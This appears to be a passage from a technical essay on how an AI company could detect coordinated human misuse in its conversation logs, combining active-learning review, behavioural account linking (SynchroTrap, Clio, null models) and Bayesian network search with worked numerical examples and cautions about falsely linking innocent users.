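Lawyers have worried that a hand-picked seed would bias the whole review towards similar documents. Cormack and Grossman reply that a random training set can also miss some kinds of relevant document. In their example, a collection holds a million emails, of which 10,000 are relevant, and 100,000 spreadsheets, of which 1,000 are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about ten relevant emails and, as likely as not, no relevant spreadsheets, so the classifier might learn to treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant. CAL has to move on to less obvious documents once it runs out of easy ones, and Cormack and Grossman find it hard to see how a bias could survive that.

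The Total Recall results support them, at least for emails. NIST's assessors sorted the relevant Bush emails into 348 subtopics of their own choosing. The baseline's recall averaged 94.6% across the subtopics, almost the same as across whole topics, so it wasn't systematically missing the rarer subtopics.

But the subtopics of one political issue share names and vocabulary, so a classifier trained on one can find documents about another. Two groups of accounts that work for the same operator may have no such overlap. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI described, one user wrote posts for a Telegram channel and another designed its logo. A classifier trained on requests for political comments would be unlikely to rank a request for a logo highly unless both mentioned the channel. A greedy policy can then spend a long time on the first group, so the team needs a rule for when to look elsewhere.

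### Reviewer error

Every method described so far learns from a reviewer who is sometimes wrong, as the simulated reviewer in the 2014 comparison was. On task A, only 31% of the documents it called relevant were relevant, yet CAL still reached 75% recall with the fewest documents read. Moderate error therefore doesn't stop CAL from working. However, the simulated reviewer always gave a document the same label, while real people sometimes label the same document differently when they read it again.

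Errors in judging relevance also affect how much a team believes it has found. In 2016 three further assessors each judged a sample of 50 Bush emails per topic. The baseline's recall was 94.5% by the official labels, but 73%, 72% and 70% by the three assessors' separate judgements and 88% by their majority vote. Grossman and colleagues explain that an assessor who wrongly calls some documents relevant makes even a perfect search look incomplete. If only 70% of the documents an assessor marks as relevant truly are, a search that finds every relevant document and nothing else will appear to have 70% recall.

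In *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, Zhang, Cormack and colleagues (2018) distinguish the share of relevant documents that the system shows the reviewer from the share that the reviewer also recognises as relevant. If the system shows 90% of the relevant documents and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, the team finds 72% of the relevant documents.

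A company can label many more conversations if a language model does the first reading. The model's errors then matter more, because almost everything it reads is irrelevant. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 10,090 conversations, of which 90 were relevant. If a language model reads them all, recognises 90% of the relevant ones and wrongly marks 1% of the others, it will mark 81 conversations correctly and 100 wrongly, so more than half of those it marks will be irrelevant.

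CAL would then train on those labels. A model tends to misread similar conversations in the same way, as Anthropic's classifiers did with résumés and Dungeons & Dragons, whereas a tired person's mistakes are scattered. If the model marks one harmless résumé request as misuse, CAL will send it more résumé requests, and the model may mark those too. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority would help less than asking three assessors, because the model's answers would share many errors. It would be safer for people to check samples of what the model marks relevant and what it rejects before CAL trains on the labels. Even a few human labels would reveal a group of harmless conversations that the model keeps getting wrong.

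### What changes with conversation logs

The lowest prevalence in the 2014 comparison was 0.25%, which is 250 times the 0.001% assumed earlier for coordinated misuse. A team can raise the prevalence by running CAL only on the conversations that a classifier has flagged. In the example, 0.9% of those are relevant, which is within the range that the researchers tested. The search would probably still be harder than in the legal collections, because the wrongly flagged conversations resemble misuse closely enough that a classifier flagged them. It also couldn't recover the ten relevant conversations that the classifier missed.

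Zhang and colleagues cite two studies in which people judged summaries faster than full documents, taking 24 seconds rather than 61 in one study and 15.5 rather than 49 in the other. In their own simulations, reviewers who saw a single sentence from each document found about as many relevant documents as those who saw the whole text. A safety team could similarly show reviewers only the highest-scoring message from each long conversation. This should work when one message reveals the misuse, such as a request to decrypt a model's hidden reasoning. It wouldn't help with the dating-app personas, whose messages all looked like ordinary role-play.

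Logs are also multilingual, and a classifier that counts words can't apply what it has learned in English to Chinese. If the seed is in English and the random documents that Auto TAR provisionally labels irrelevant include Chinese conversations, the classifier may even treat common Chinese words as signs of irrelevance. Auto TAR also reduces words to their stems in a way that assumes English. A company could replace the word counts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces and that are similar for texts with similar meanings, even in different languages. The experiments described here didn't test that change, so their results may not apply to it.

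Repetition makes the usual measures misleading. If forty accounts send nearly the same request for a vitamin-pill review, CAL will find one and then send the reviewer the other thirty-nine. Recall rises with each one, but the reviewer learns little after the first few. It would be better to group near-identical conversations, have the reviewer read one or two from each group, and count the accounts found instead of the conversations.

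The hardest problem arises when the text is innocuous. Suppose 400 satisfied customers send the same request as the forty accounts. A classifier that sees only the words must give all 440 conversations the same score, however many the reviewer labels. About 9% of the conversations the reviewer reads from this group will therefore be relevant, and further training won't raise that share.

The classifier can separate the two groups only if it has information from outside the text. Legal review already uses such information. In the 2014 comparison, the classifier used each email's sender, recipients, date and time as well as its words, so it could learn that a particular correspondent mattered. For conversation logs, the company could add the payment card, the device, the hours of activity or the prompt template to the classifier's input. If the forty accounts share a card, a few labels could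 be enough for the classifier to rank the rest above the 400 customers.

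## How can separate accounts be linked from their behaviour?

Conversation logs, unlike emails, don't show who is connected to whom. One operator's accounts may never interact, so a company that wants to treat them as a network has to infer the links from what the accounts have in common.

### Infrastructure, timing and content

Separate accounts can be linked by infrastructure they share outside the conversation, such as a payment card, an internet address or a device. An operator with forty accounts rarely has a separate card and computer for each, because they cost money. Accounts can also be linked by timing, if they are active in the same minutes or take turns. Their conversations can link them too, if they share a prompt template or an unusual topic, or contain messages with similar embeddings.

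A company may not have all of this evidence for every account. According to Anthropic, proxy services spread their accounts across its own API and third-party cloud platforms. For accounts on a cloud platform, the payment records presumably stay with the platform.

### From shared traits to a network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for linking accounts through shared behavioural traits. The analyst first chooses a kind of behaviour that independent people would be unlikely to share, then builds a graph connecting each account to every trait it has. From this, the analyst makes a second graph that contains only the accounts, with a line between any two that had a trait in common. After removing the weakest lines, the analyst examines the groups of accounts that are still connected.

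The lines need weights, because a trait that many accounts share is weak evidence that any two of them are linked. A standard weight is ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that have the trait. On a service with a million accounts, a payment card used by two accounts has a weight of 13.1, a network exit (the address from which traffic reaches the service) used by 1,000 has a weight of 6.9, and a prompt template used by 100,000 has a weight of 2.4.

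Each account then becomes a list of weights, with a zero for every trait it lacks. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two lists, treated as vectors. To calculate it, the program multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by both vectors' lengths. The result runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts with identical traits.

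Suppose accounts A, B and C each have one card, one exit and one template, as common as those above. A and B share the card and the template, while A and C share the exit and the template. Both pairs have a similarity of 0.67 without weights, but weighting raises the similarity of A and B to 0.79 and lowers that of A and C to 0.24.

### SynchroTrap at Facebook

Facebook was using a related method on a very large scale several years earlier. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe SynchroTrap, a system that looks for accounts doing the same thing at about the same time. They argue that attackers' accounts tend to act together because machines cost money to run and customers who buy followers or likes set deadlines.

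SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object. For logins and photo uploads, the object is the internet address. For page likes, app installations and Instagram follows, it is the page, the app or the person followed. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set period, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions (Jaccard similarity). If two accounts each log in 20 times from one address in a week and 15 of those logins match, their similarity is 15/(20 + 20 − 15), or 0.6.

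The system links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. An account therefore joins a cluster if it resembles just one member, even when it has little in common with the rest. This makes the method fast enough for hundreds of millions of users, but one mistaken link can merge two unrelated groups.

Timing is much more informative when accounts must also share an object, such as an IP address, because thousands of strangers use Facebook in any given minute but few do so from the same address. This requirement also means the system doesn't have to compare every account with every other. Some addresses were still a problem because more than 100,000 people a day logged in from them.

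In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the sampled accounts were malicious for each of the five kinds of activity. Facebook's existing defences had caught only about 253,000 of these accounts, although two of the activities had no earlier defence to compare.

These results depended on discarding clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. The security staff chose that minimum because almost every account in larger clusters proved malicious. An AI company using the same minimum would discard the 16 accounts of the Iranian surveillance units. Cao and colleagues measured only precision, so it is unclear how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed.

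### Five tests on Twitter

Pacheco and colleagues showed that one method could work with very different traits. The table lists their five case studies.

| Shared trait | Rule for linking two accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Account names | both had used the same name at different times | 7,879 accounts, including one group of 722 that shared 181 names |
| Images of the Hong Kong protests | among the most similar 1% of links | 315 accounts in three groups, one for the protests and two against |
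| Hashtags before the 2018 US midterm elections | the same sequence of at least five in one day | 1,809 accounts |
| Retweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation | among the most similar 0.5% of links | separate groups for and against the organisation |
| Posting times in cryptocurrency discussions | among the most similar 0.5% of links | groups promoting particular coins, along with unrelated spam and advertising |

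In two of the three cases where the researchers could check, most of the coordinated accounts looked like people, so a search for bots would have missed them. The method can't distinguish harmful coordination from harmless coordination, so the researchers recommend inspecting each suspicious cluster by hand.

An AI company could use the same approach by replacing hashtags with prompt templates, and retweets with the documents that users paste in. The third rule in the table is the most attractive, because two people acting independently are unlikely to produce the same long sequence by accident. Rules that keep the top 1% or 0.5% of links are weaker, because they will always flag some accounts, even when nobody is coordinating.

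### What chance would produce

A better rule compares the overlap between two accounts with what they would share by chance. Suppose users choose among 10,000 prompt templates and two accounts have each used 50. If every template is equally popular, unrelated accounts would share 50 × 50/10,000, or 0.25, on average. Five shared templates would be suspicious, because the chance of unrelated accounts sharing that many is below 1 in 100,000. But if half of all accounts use each of the 20 most popular templates, two unrelated accounts will share about five of those 20 on average.

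Whether an overlap counts as more than chance therefore depends on what the model of chance takes into account. Catalano and Mantegna (2026) compare four such models in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, using data on genomes, trade and food. The simplest treats all traits as equally popular. They show that in sparse networks, the main correction to this model's expected overlap depends on how unequal the traits' popularity really is.

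In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to social media. In principle, their method shuffles every use of every item among the accounts, keeping each account as active and each item as popular as before, but they approximate the shuffle by drawing random items. They make 100,000 random comparisons for each pair of accounts. The pair's p-value is the share of those comparisons in which the similarity is at least as high as the one observed.

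Very active accounts can look similar by chance. Two pairs of accounts in a Cuban dataset both had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a figure that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. Two unrelated accounts with 500 hashtag uses each will typically have a similarity above 0.9, so a fixed threshold would flag many unrelated heavy users.

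Testing every pair of accounts can also produce many false links. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a p-value of 1 in 100,000 could occur by chance in as many as five million of them. Catalano and Mantegna use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With an acceptable error rate of 5%, a pair of these accounts would need a p-value of 1 in 10 trillion, which is far too small to measure with 100,000 random comparisons. Silva and colleagues don't make this correction and use their p-values only to rank accounts.

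They tested the ranking on nine Twitter datasets with about 152,000 accounts, including some that Twitter had attributed to state-backed operations. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen account from an operation ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but it scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.34 on an Iranian one, where it tended to rank ordinary accounts above the operation's.

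Those scores cover only accounts with enough activity to compare, including about half of the accounts in the operations. Roughly one in two of the accounts covered belonged to an operation. In a log where one conversation in 100,000 is relevant, the same ranking would put far more innocent accounts near the top.

A large campaign can also weaken the evidence against itself by making its operator's template look popular. If 5,000 of a million accounts use the template, its weight is 5.3, compared with 13.1 if two accounts use it, even though one operator is behind them all in both cases. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this bias. A company could reduce the bias by measuring popularity among long-standing customers it has already checked.

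### Grouping conversations by meaning

Links based on exact templates fail when the wording changes. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, compares conversations by meaning instead. A model first summarises each conversation by answering a question about it, such as what the user asked for. Clio then turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps. Finally, a model reads a sample from each group and writes a title for the group.

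The question determines what the groups have in common. Asking about the topic will group everyone who writes about vitamin pills, while asking about the user's prompting style, an option Tamkin and colleagues mention, is more likely to reveal a shared template.

In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages, Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 categories. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful topics. Staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and found 96% of them accurate. On average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. These figures show that Clio sorts topics well, but none of the tests measured how many coordinated campaigns it would find.

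Clio found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Another group contained sexually explicit role-play from accounts that all used the same complex prompt structure. Clio also flagged heavy traffic from several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases. A search for matching text would have missed several of these operations because of the formats they used.

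Small campaigns are harder to find, because k-means puts every conversation into some group, and a few unusual ones can go unnoticed among similar but more ordinary ones. Sampling makes them even harder to find. If 100 of a day's 10 million conversations are relevant, a sample of 100,000 will contain one on average, and one conversation can't form a cluster. Running Clio on the whole log would avoid the sampling problem at a modest cost.

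Most published work following Clio is about usage statistics and privacy. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025) used Clio to study the work people do with Claude. *Urania* (2025) replaces Clio's informal safeguards with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the output. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) and *CanaryBench* (2026) examine how such systems can leak private information.

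A system that hides each person's contribution would be of little use to safety teams, who need to identify individual accounts. Clio normally discards groups with too few accounts, but Anthropic turns that protection off for safety work and lets authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built "behavioral fingerprinting" systems and tools for detecting coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but it gave no figures for their accuracy.

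The best recent evidence on linking accounts by their behaviour comes from Telegram. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) mixed real posts from up to 195 channels with fictional campaigns that a language model wrote for groups of 5 to 20 invented channels. Matching identical text worked perfectly on copied posts, but its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 (0.5 is chance) when each channel paraphrased. Matching posting times had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, and 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread the posts over six hours.

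Comparing embeddings worked much better. It scored 1.00 on every campaign in which each channel made four campaign posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when each channel made one campaign post a day about a vague claim, at most one of the ten highest-ranked channels belonged to the campaign, on average. Many of the real channels it wrongly flagged were news aggregators and outlets that relayed the same sources.

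Every method failed in a second test, in which language models also wrote the background posts. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones were, as measured by embeddings. AI companies may face the same problem, because software agents write many of the prompts in their logs and may make unrelated customers look alike.

### Innocent causes of links

Accounts often share an internet address for innocent reasons. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that a single address may represent hundreds or even thousands of users, because internet providers, VPNs and proxies put many customers behind it. Cloudflare's examples are neighbours in an apartment building and employees on a company VPN. Offices may also pay for everyone's account with one card, and their staff work the same hours on similar tasks.

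Students who copy the same essay prompt may also share the campus network and work on the evening before the deadline, which links their accounts in several ways at once. Giving rare traits more weight doesn't help here, because a prompt that only thirty accounts have ever used will look like strong evidence that those accounts belong together.

Legitimate resellers buy access for many customers, who may share a payment card and a network exit without knowing of each other. Popular agent software can send the same long instructions from every account that uses it, and may start scheduled jobs on the hour. On Twitter, the largest hashtag group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day was 404 accounts using Backfire Trump, an app that posted a message to the president whenever someone died from gun violence. Its users may each have chosen to install it.

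People also copy prompts from websites, so their messages can match, just as news readers send identical messages when they click a share button. A company can remove some of these links by deleting the standard instructions of known software before it compares conversations, and by giving little weight to known VPN exits and campus networks. It can't list every office or popular prompt, so it will still link some innocent people, which can harm them. Operators can also fake or break links, so the absence of a link is weak evidence of innocence.

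### Adding up the evidence for two accounts

A team can combine several links by multiplying odds. Suppose one operator controls 1,000 of a service's million accounts and every other account has its own operator. Then about 500,000 of the 500 billion pairs share an operator, so the odds for a random pair are 1 in a million. These and the following numbers are invented.

Each link between two accounts multiplies the odds that they share an operator by how much more common that link is among pairs with the same operator than among other pairs. If 30% of same-operator pairs share a card and 0.001% of other pairs do, a shared card multiplies the odds by 30,000. If the figures for a shared network exit are 40% and 2%, it multiplies them by 20. Together, the two links raise starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 to 0.6 to 1, a probability of 37.5%.

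This calculation assumes that unrelated accounts that share a card are no more likely than other unrelated accounts to share an exit, which is often false. In the example, about five million unrelated pairs share a card, and a single reseller who paid for 3,200 customers with one card would produce that many. Some of those customers would probably also connect through the reseller's server. If 20% of unrelated pairs that share a card also share an exit, the shared exit multiplies the odds by only 40%/20%, or 2.

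| Evidence | Multiplier | Odds | Probability of a shared operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| Shared card | 30,000 | 0.03 | 2.9% |
| Shared card and exit, treated as independent | 30,000 × 20 | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| Shared card and exit, allowing for the reseller | 30,000 × 2 | 0.06 | 5.7% |

Treating the links as independent makes the probability more than six times too high. If more than 40% of unrelated pairs with the same card shared an exit, finding the second link should make the team less confident, because it would point towards the reseller.

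Multiplying may still be useful for ranking accounts. Silva and colleagues found that multiplying p-values across different kinds of evidence gave slightly better rankings on average than keeping only the strongest, although they knew the evidence was not independent. A team that needs a probability should instead estimate the multiplier for each combination of traits from pairs it has already investigated.

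Keeping the kinds of evidence separate also helps. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes networks with a separate layer for each kind of behaviour, as an alternative to a single merged network. With separate layers for payment cards, network exits, timing and prompts, a reviewer can see which links connect the accounts in a cluster and check whether those links have a common innocent cause. A shared operator may also be innocent, since a company can run a thousand accounts for ordinary work.

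## How does a finding in one account change what to read in linked accounts?

A team that has linked accounts still has to decide how far a relevant conversation in one account should move the others up its reading list. Intelligence analysts face a similar choice, and Nevo proposed a probability model for them in *Information Selection in Intelligence Processing* (2011). Nevo later published it with Dimitrov and Kress in *Finding the needles in the haystack* (2016). Turner and colleagues then made the model fast enough for larger networks.

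### Relevant people and relevant messages

The model uses the network described earlier, in which people who have exchanged a message are linked. Each person *u* is either relevant to the search (*Z*(*u*) = 1) or not (*Z*(*u*) = 0), and the reviewer has to infer which from the messages.

Nevo assumes *homophily*, the tendency of linked people to be alike, while admitting that it may not always hold. A Markov random field expresses this assumption by giving each linked pair a weight *w*, which is higher if both people are relevant or both are irrelevant. The probability of any complete list of who is relevant is proportional to the product of these weights:

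Pr(*Z*) = (1/*K*) × product of *w*(*Z*(*u*), *Z*(*v*)) over all linked pairs *u* and *v*

The constant *K* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Each linked pair also has its own rate *P*(*u*, *v*), the chance that a message between them is relevant. The reviewer doesn't know this rate, so the model gives it a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The values of *a* and *b* depend on whether both people are relevant, only one is, or neither is. They work like counts of relevant and irrelevant messages already read, so after the reviewer reads *s* relevant and *f* irrelevant messages between the pair, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*).

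A relevant message therefore raises the estimated rate for the pair that exchanged it. It also makes both people more likely to be relevant, which raises the estimates for their other correspondents.

Nevo adds that a conversation can reveal who someone is, for example when a speaker mentions their job. In a worked example, four conversations involve a first person and two others, each of whom starts with a 50% chance of being relevant. After three conversations, the chances for the two others are 55% and 57%. The fourth conversation is irrelevant but reveals that the first person is relevant, which raises both chances to 62%. A harmless conversation in an AI log could be just as informative if the user mentioned their employer.

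### Three people in a line

Suppose A and B write to each other, as do B and C, but A and C never do. The weight is 1.5 for two people who are alike and 1 for two who differ. Turner and colleagues used these weights and the Beta distributions in the table, among others, in their tests.

| Who is relevant | Chance before reading | Distribution of the A–B rate | Average rate | Chance after one relevant A–B message | New average rate |
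|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither A nor B | 30% | Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 8% | 0.18 |
| only one of them | 40% | Beta(1, 4) | 0.20 | 21% | 0.33 |
| both | 30% | Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 71% | 0.91 |

Before anyone reads any messages, an A–B message has a 0.38 chance of being relevant (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9), as does a B–C message.

The reviewer now reads one A–B message and finds it relevant. To update each row, the program multiplies the row's chance by its average rate and divides by 0.38. For the last row, this gives 0.3 × 0.9/0.38, or 71%. Combining the new chances with the new rates raises the probability that the next A–B message is relevant from 0.38 to about 0.73.

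B's chance of being relevant has risen from 50% to 82%. C matches B with probability 1.5/(1.5 + 1), or 60%, so C's chance rises from 50% to 56%. The first B–C message now has a 53% chance of being relevant, although nobody has read anything that C wrote. If the A–B message had been irrelevant, the chance would have fallen to 17% for the next A–B message and 29% for the first B–C message.

The effect shrinks quickly with distance. If C also wrote to a fourth person, D, the relevant A–B message would raise the figure for the first C–D message only from 0.38 to 0.41. The B–C figure also can't exceed 0.62, however many relevant messages the reviewer finds between A and B, because even if B is certainly relevant there is still a 40% chance that C isn't. To raise it further, the reviewer has to read messages between B and C.

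### Updating a large network

Three people can be relevant or irrelevant in eight combinations. The number of combinations for 234 people has 71 digits. A program can avoid listing them all by handling one person at a time, but in a densely linked group it still needs a table of every combination within the group. If forty accounts share a payment card and each is linked to all the others, that table has 2<sup>40</sup> rows, or about 1.1 trillion. Duncan (2013), in *Algorithms for efficient intelligence collection*, wrote software for the model. Turner and colleagues cite this work as evidence that exact updating becomes impractical somewhere between 100 and 700 people, depending on how densely they are connected.

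Their alternative is the *Bayes linear* method. It keeps only an average for each person, which serves as the estimated chance of being relevant, and a covariance for each pair, which measures how strongly the two vary together. Let *Y* be the number of relevant messages found so far between one pair. The update for any person is:

new estimate of *Z* = old estimate + Cov(*Z*, *Y*)/Var(*Y*) × (*Y* − expected *Y*)

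The last bracket measures how surprising the result was, and the covariance determines how much that surprise changes the estimate for this person. When the reviewer has read messages between several pairs, matrices replace the single numbers.

In the three-person example, *Y* is 1 and its expected value was 0.38, so the surprise is 0.62. The variance of *Y* is 0.38 × 0.62, or 0.2356. Its covariance is 0.12 with B's relevance and 0.024 with C's. The formula raises B's probability of relevance to 0.5 + (0.12/0.2356) × 0.62, or 82%, and C's to 56%, the same results as before.

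The method is exact for a single reading, but errors appear as readings accumulate. After three relevant A–B messages in a row, its estimate for B is 94%, when the exact figure is 97%. After seven, the estimate is 100.3%, which is impossible. Turner and colleagues add a constraint that keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%, and derive a formula that keeps the method fast.

They compared it with exact updating on a network of 17 people linked to the 1998 bombing of the US embassy in Tanzania, plus 17 invented bystanders. After 300 readings, most estimates of a person's relevance were within 0.1 of the exact ones, and searches using either method found about the same number of relevant messages. Turner warns in a later thesis, *Inference and decision making in large weakly dependent graphical models* (2017), that the method approximates poorly when the relationship between relevance and the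 observations isn't linear. For those cases, Turner proposes a sequential Monte Carlo method, which keeps many possible answers and gives more weight to those that fit the readings.

The amount of computation grows at worst with the cube of the number of accounts. Ten thousand accounts need about a trillion steps, which is manageable. For a million accounts, the covariances alone would fill about eight terabytes, and the program would have to revise them after each reading. A company would therefore have to run the method on the accounts around a lead rather than on its whole customer base.

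### The Enron tests

The smallest Enron network that Turner and colleagues searched had 234 people, 275 links and 4,958 emails, of which 260 were relevant. In each of 30 runs, a simulated reviewer read 1,000 emails. Reading at random would have found about 52 relevant ones. The Bayes linear searches found more than searches that estimated each pair separately, and more than searches that used exact updating. Bayes linear updating is an approximation, but exact updating is only exact if its assumptions are true, and the two methods started from different assumptions about how strongly people were linked.

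Exact updating was impractical on three larger networks, with 448, 669 and 1,641 people. On all three, the Bayes linear search beat the search that treated pairs separately. In the 669-person network, it made more than half of its readings on the most productive tenth of the links, while the other search made less than half of its readings there. The advantage shrinks as reading continues, because the other search eventually finds the productive pairs too. Knowing the network therefore helps most when the reviewer can read only a small part of the collection.

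The researchers counted an email as relevant if it contained the word "money" or "finance", so a keyword search would have found all 260 relevant emails. Neither search used the text to rank emails, so the tests don't show whether network search would beat or improve continuous active learning, which does use the text. The definition may have made the task harder for network search in one respect, because many unrelated employees write about money, while people who share a secret plan would probably be more tightly grouped.

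The simulated reviewer also never made a mistake. The network was sparse, with an average of 2.4 links per person in the smallest version, whereas one shared card can link forty accounts to one another. Duncan's tests on networks built from other real data support the main result, but the consistent advantage Duncan reports over simpler methods was for networks where the relevant sources formed clusters.

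### Combining what people write with whom they know

*Vertex nomination* ranks people instead of messages. The searcher knows a few relevant people and wants to find others like them. Coppersmith and Priebe (2012), in *Vertex Nomination via Content and Context*, give each candidate two scores. The context score is the number of known relevant people the candidate communicates with. The content score is the number of the candidate's links that carry the topic of interest. They combine the two with a weight *γ* between 0 and 1:

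score = (1 − *γ*) × context + *γ* × content

In one simulated setting, 32 of 184 people are relevant and the searcher knows eight of them. Any two people communicate about the topic of interest with probability 0.2, or 0.4 if both are relevant, and about something else with probability 0.2. On average, an undiscovered relevant person has contact with 4.8 of the eight known people, compared with 3.2 for anyone else, and has 42.8 links on the topic, compared with 36.6. Each gap is only slightly larger than the ordinary variation between people, so ranking people by either count alone will often produce mistakes. Adding the two counts helps because a person who is high on one by chance will often be lower on the other.

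Combining the two kinds of evidence usually worked best in the simulations, but context alone did better than an equal mix when the searcher already knew three quarters of the relevant people. Levin, Priebe and Lyzinski later proved necessary and sufficient conditions for the combination to do better than either kind alone (*On the role of features in vertex nomination*, 2020).

Coppersmith and Priebe also tested the scores on 184 Enron email addresses. They drew random groups of ten and kept those whose members emailed one another unusually often and about different topics from everyone else. Combining the scores worked better in almost all of these groups. Because they had selected groups that fitted their assumptions, the result doesn't show how often a real conspiracy would fit them.

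Lee and Priebe (2012) provide a harder test in *Bayesian Vertex Nomination*. Their version estimates each person's probability of being relevant, so the searcher doesn't have to choose *γ*. They tested it on one week of Enron emails and ten people who had committed fraud, running it once for each of the 252 ways to label five of the ten as known fraudsters. The top nominee was one of the other five in 10% of runs, compared with 3% by chance. In artificial networks with the same estimated communication rates, the top nominee was correct 50% of the time. The difference suggests that the real fraudsters' emails fitted the model's assumptions poorly.

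Small groups were also much harder to find. In the simulated setting, the top nominee was correct 83% of the time when eight of 32 relevant people were known, but only 9% of the time when two of eight were known. This suggests that searches for clusters as small as the 16 accounts of the Iranian surveillance units may do poorly.

### A version for conversation logs

No published test applies these models to an AI company's logs. The following adaptation is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

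Each conversation belongs to only one account, so each account would have its own relevance, *Z*, and its own rate of relevant conversations. An account not involved in coordinated misuse has a rate of zero by definition. Suppose that half of the conversations in a relevant account are relevant, since its user may also do ordinary work there. Reading one account would then provide information about another only through the inferred links between them.

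Let *q* be the chance that two linked accounts share an operator. Suppose that an operator who misuses one account also misuses any other account it controls with probability 0.9, and that one in 1,000 accounts is relevant overall. After a reviewer finds misuse in one account, the chance that the other is relevant is:

0.9 × *q* + 0.001 × (1 − *q*)

A finding in one account is weaker evidence about a linked account when the link is weaker. But the finding can also make it more likely that the two accounts share an operator. In the earlier example of a million accounts, two random accounts with the same card and network exit had a 5.7% chance of sharing an operator, after allowing for resellers. That figure started from odds of one in a million, because almost every customer had only one account. People who run coordinated misuse have more accounts, so the starting odds are higher once the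 reviewer knows that one of the two belongs to such a person. The table shows how much difference this makes if the card and exit are as informative for these accounts as for others.

| Accounts the operator controls | Chance that the linked account shares the operator | Chance that its next conversation is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 35% | 16% |
| 100 | 86% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 44% |

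The same link can therefore be very weak or nearly conclusive evidence, depending on how many accounts misusers usually run. A company could estimate that number from past cases, but the estimate would probably be too high because large networks are easier to notice.

In the earlier example, 0.9% of the conversations that a classifier flagged were relevant. A linked account is a better choice than a random flagged conversation whenever *q* is above about 2%. If each link is 35% likely to be real, the chance of a relevant conversation is 16% one link away from the finding, 5.6% two links away, 2.0% three links away and 0.7% four links away. At the fourth link, the team would do better to go back to the flagged conversations. These comparisons count only relevant conversations found, not the intrusion on innocent users.

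The Bayes linear method can easily include uncertain links. If two accounts share an operator with probability *q*, their covariance is *q* times what it would be if they certainly shared one. These probabilities must be consistent with one another, so if A almost certainly shares an operator with B, and B with C, the company can't treat A and C as unrelated.

Copying the link strengths from the Enron tests would be a mistake. Turner and colleagues set them by dividing a fixed strength by the number of links that the better-connected person has. They also started each person at a 25% chance of being relevant. With these settings, if two accounts are linked only to each other, learning that one is relevant raises the other from 25% to 85%. If forty accounts are all linked to one another, the same finding raises each of the rest only to 32%. With 1,000 accounts, it raises them to 25.3%. Links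 this weak make sense for strangers who share a VPN exit, but they are much too weak for a marketing firm with forty accounts on one card.

A better design might represent the suspected operator as a separate point in the network. The forty accounts would then need 40 links to the operator instead of 780 to one another. If they had no other links, exact updating would also become easy, because the program would only have to calculate two cases, one where the operator is relevant and one where it isn't.

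Turner and colleagues note that different people can start with different chances of being relevant. A company could set each account's starting chance from the scores that a text classifier gives its conversations, then revise it using the links. This would combine content and context, as vertex nomination does. The results would be more useful for deciding what to read than for deciding whom to ban. Lee and Priebe found that changing their starting assumptions barely altered the ranking but did alter the probabilities, and they advise against taking the probabilities at face value.

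### Wrong labels and shared accounts

Nevo leaves labelling errors to future research, but they could easily outnumber true findings in a log. In the earlier example, only 45% of a language model's positive labels were right, so each should raise suspicion of linked accounts a little less than half as much as a finding known to be correct.

Discounting each label separately isn't enough if the errors are related, like the résumé mistakes described earlier. If thirty job seekers use the same template, the template causes the wrong labels and also links the accounts, so each wrong label makes the other accounts look more suspicious. After five such labels, the program would rate the whole group as highly suspicious because of one repeated mistake. A person should therefore check the labels before they affect other accounts.

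In a reseller's account, one relevant conversation is little evidence about the other customers. The company could expect a lower rate of relevant conversations in such accounts and, after a finding, raise its estimates for linked accounts by less. If it can tell the customers apart, for instance by language or working hours, it could treat each as a separate account.

### When linked accounts aren't alike

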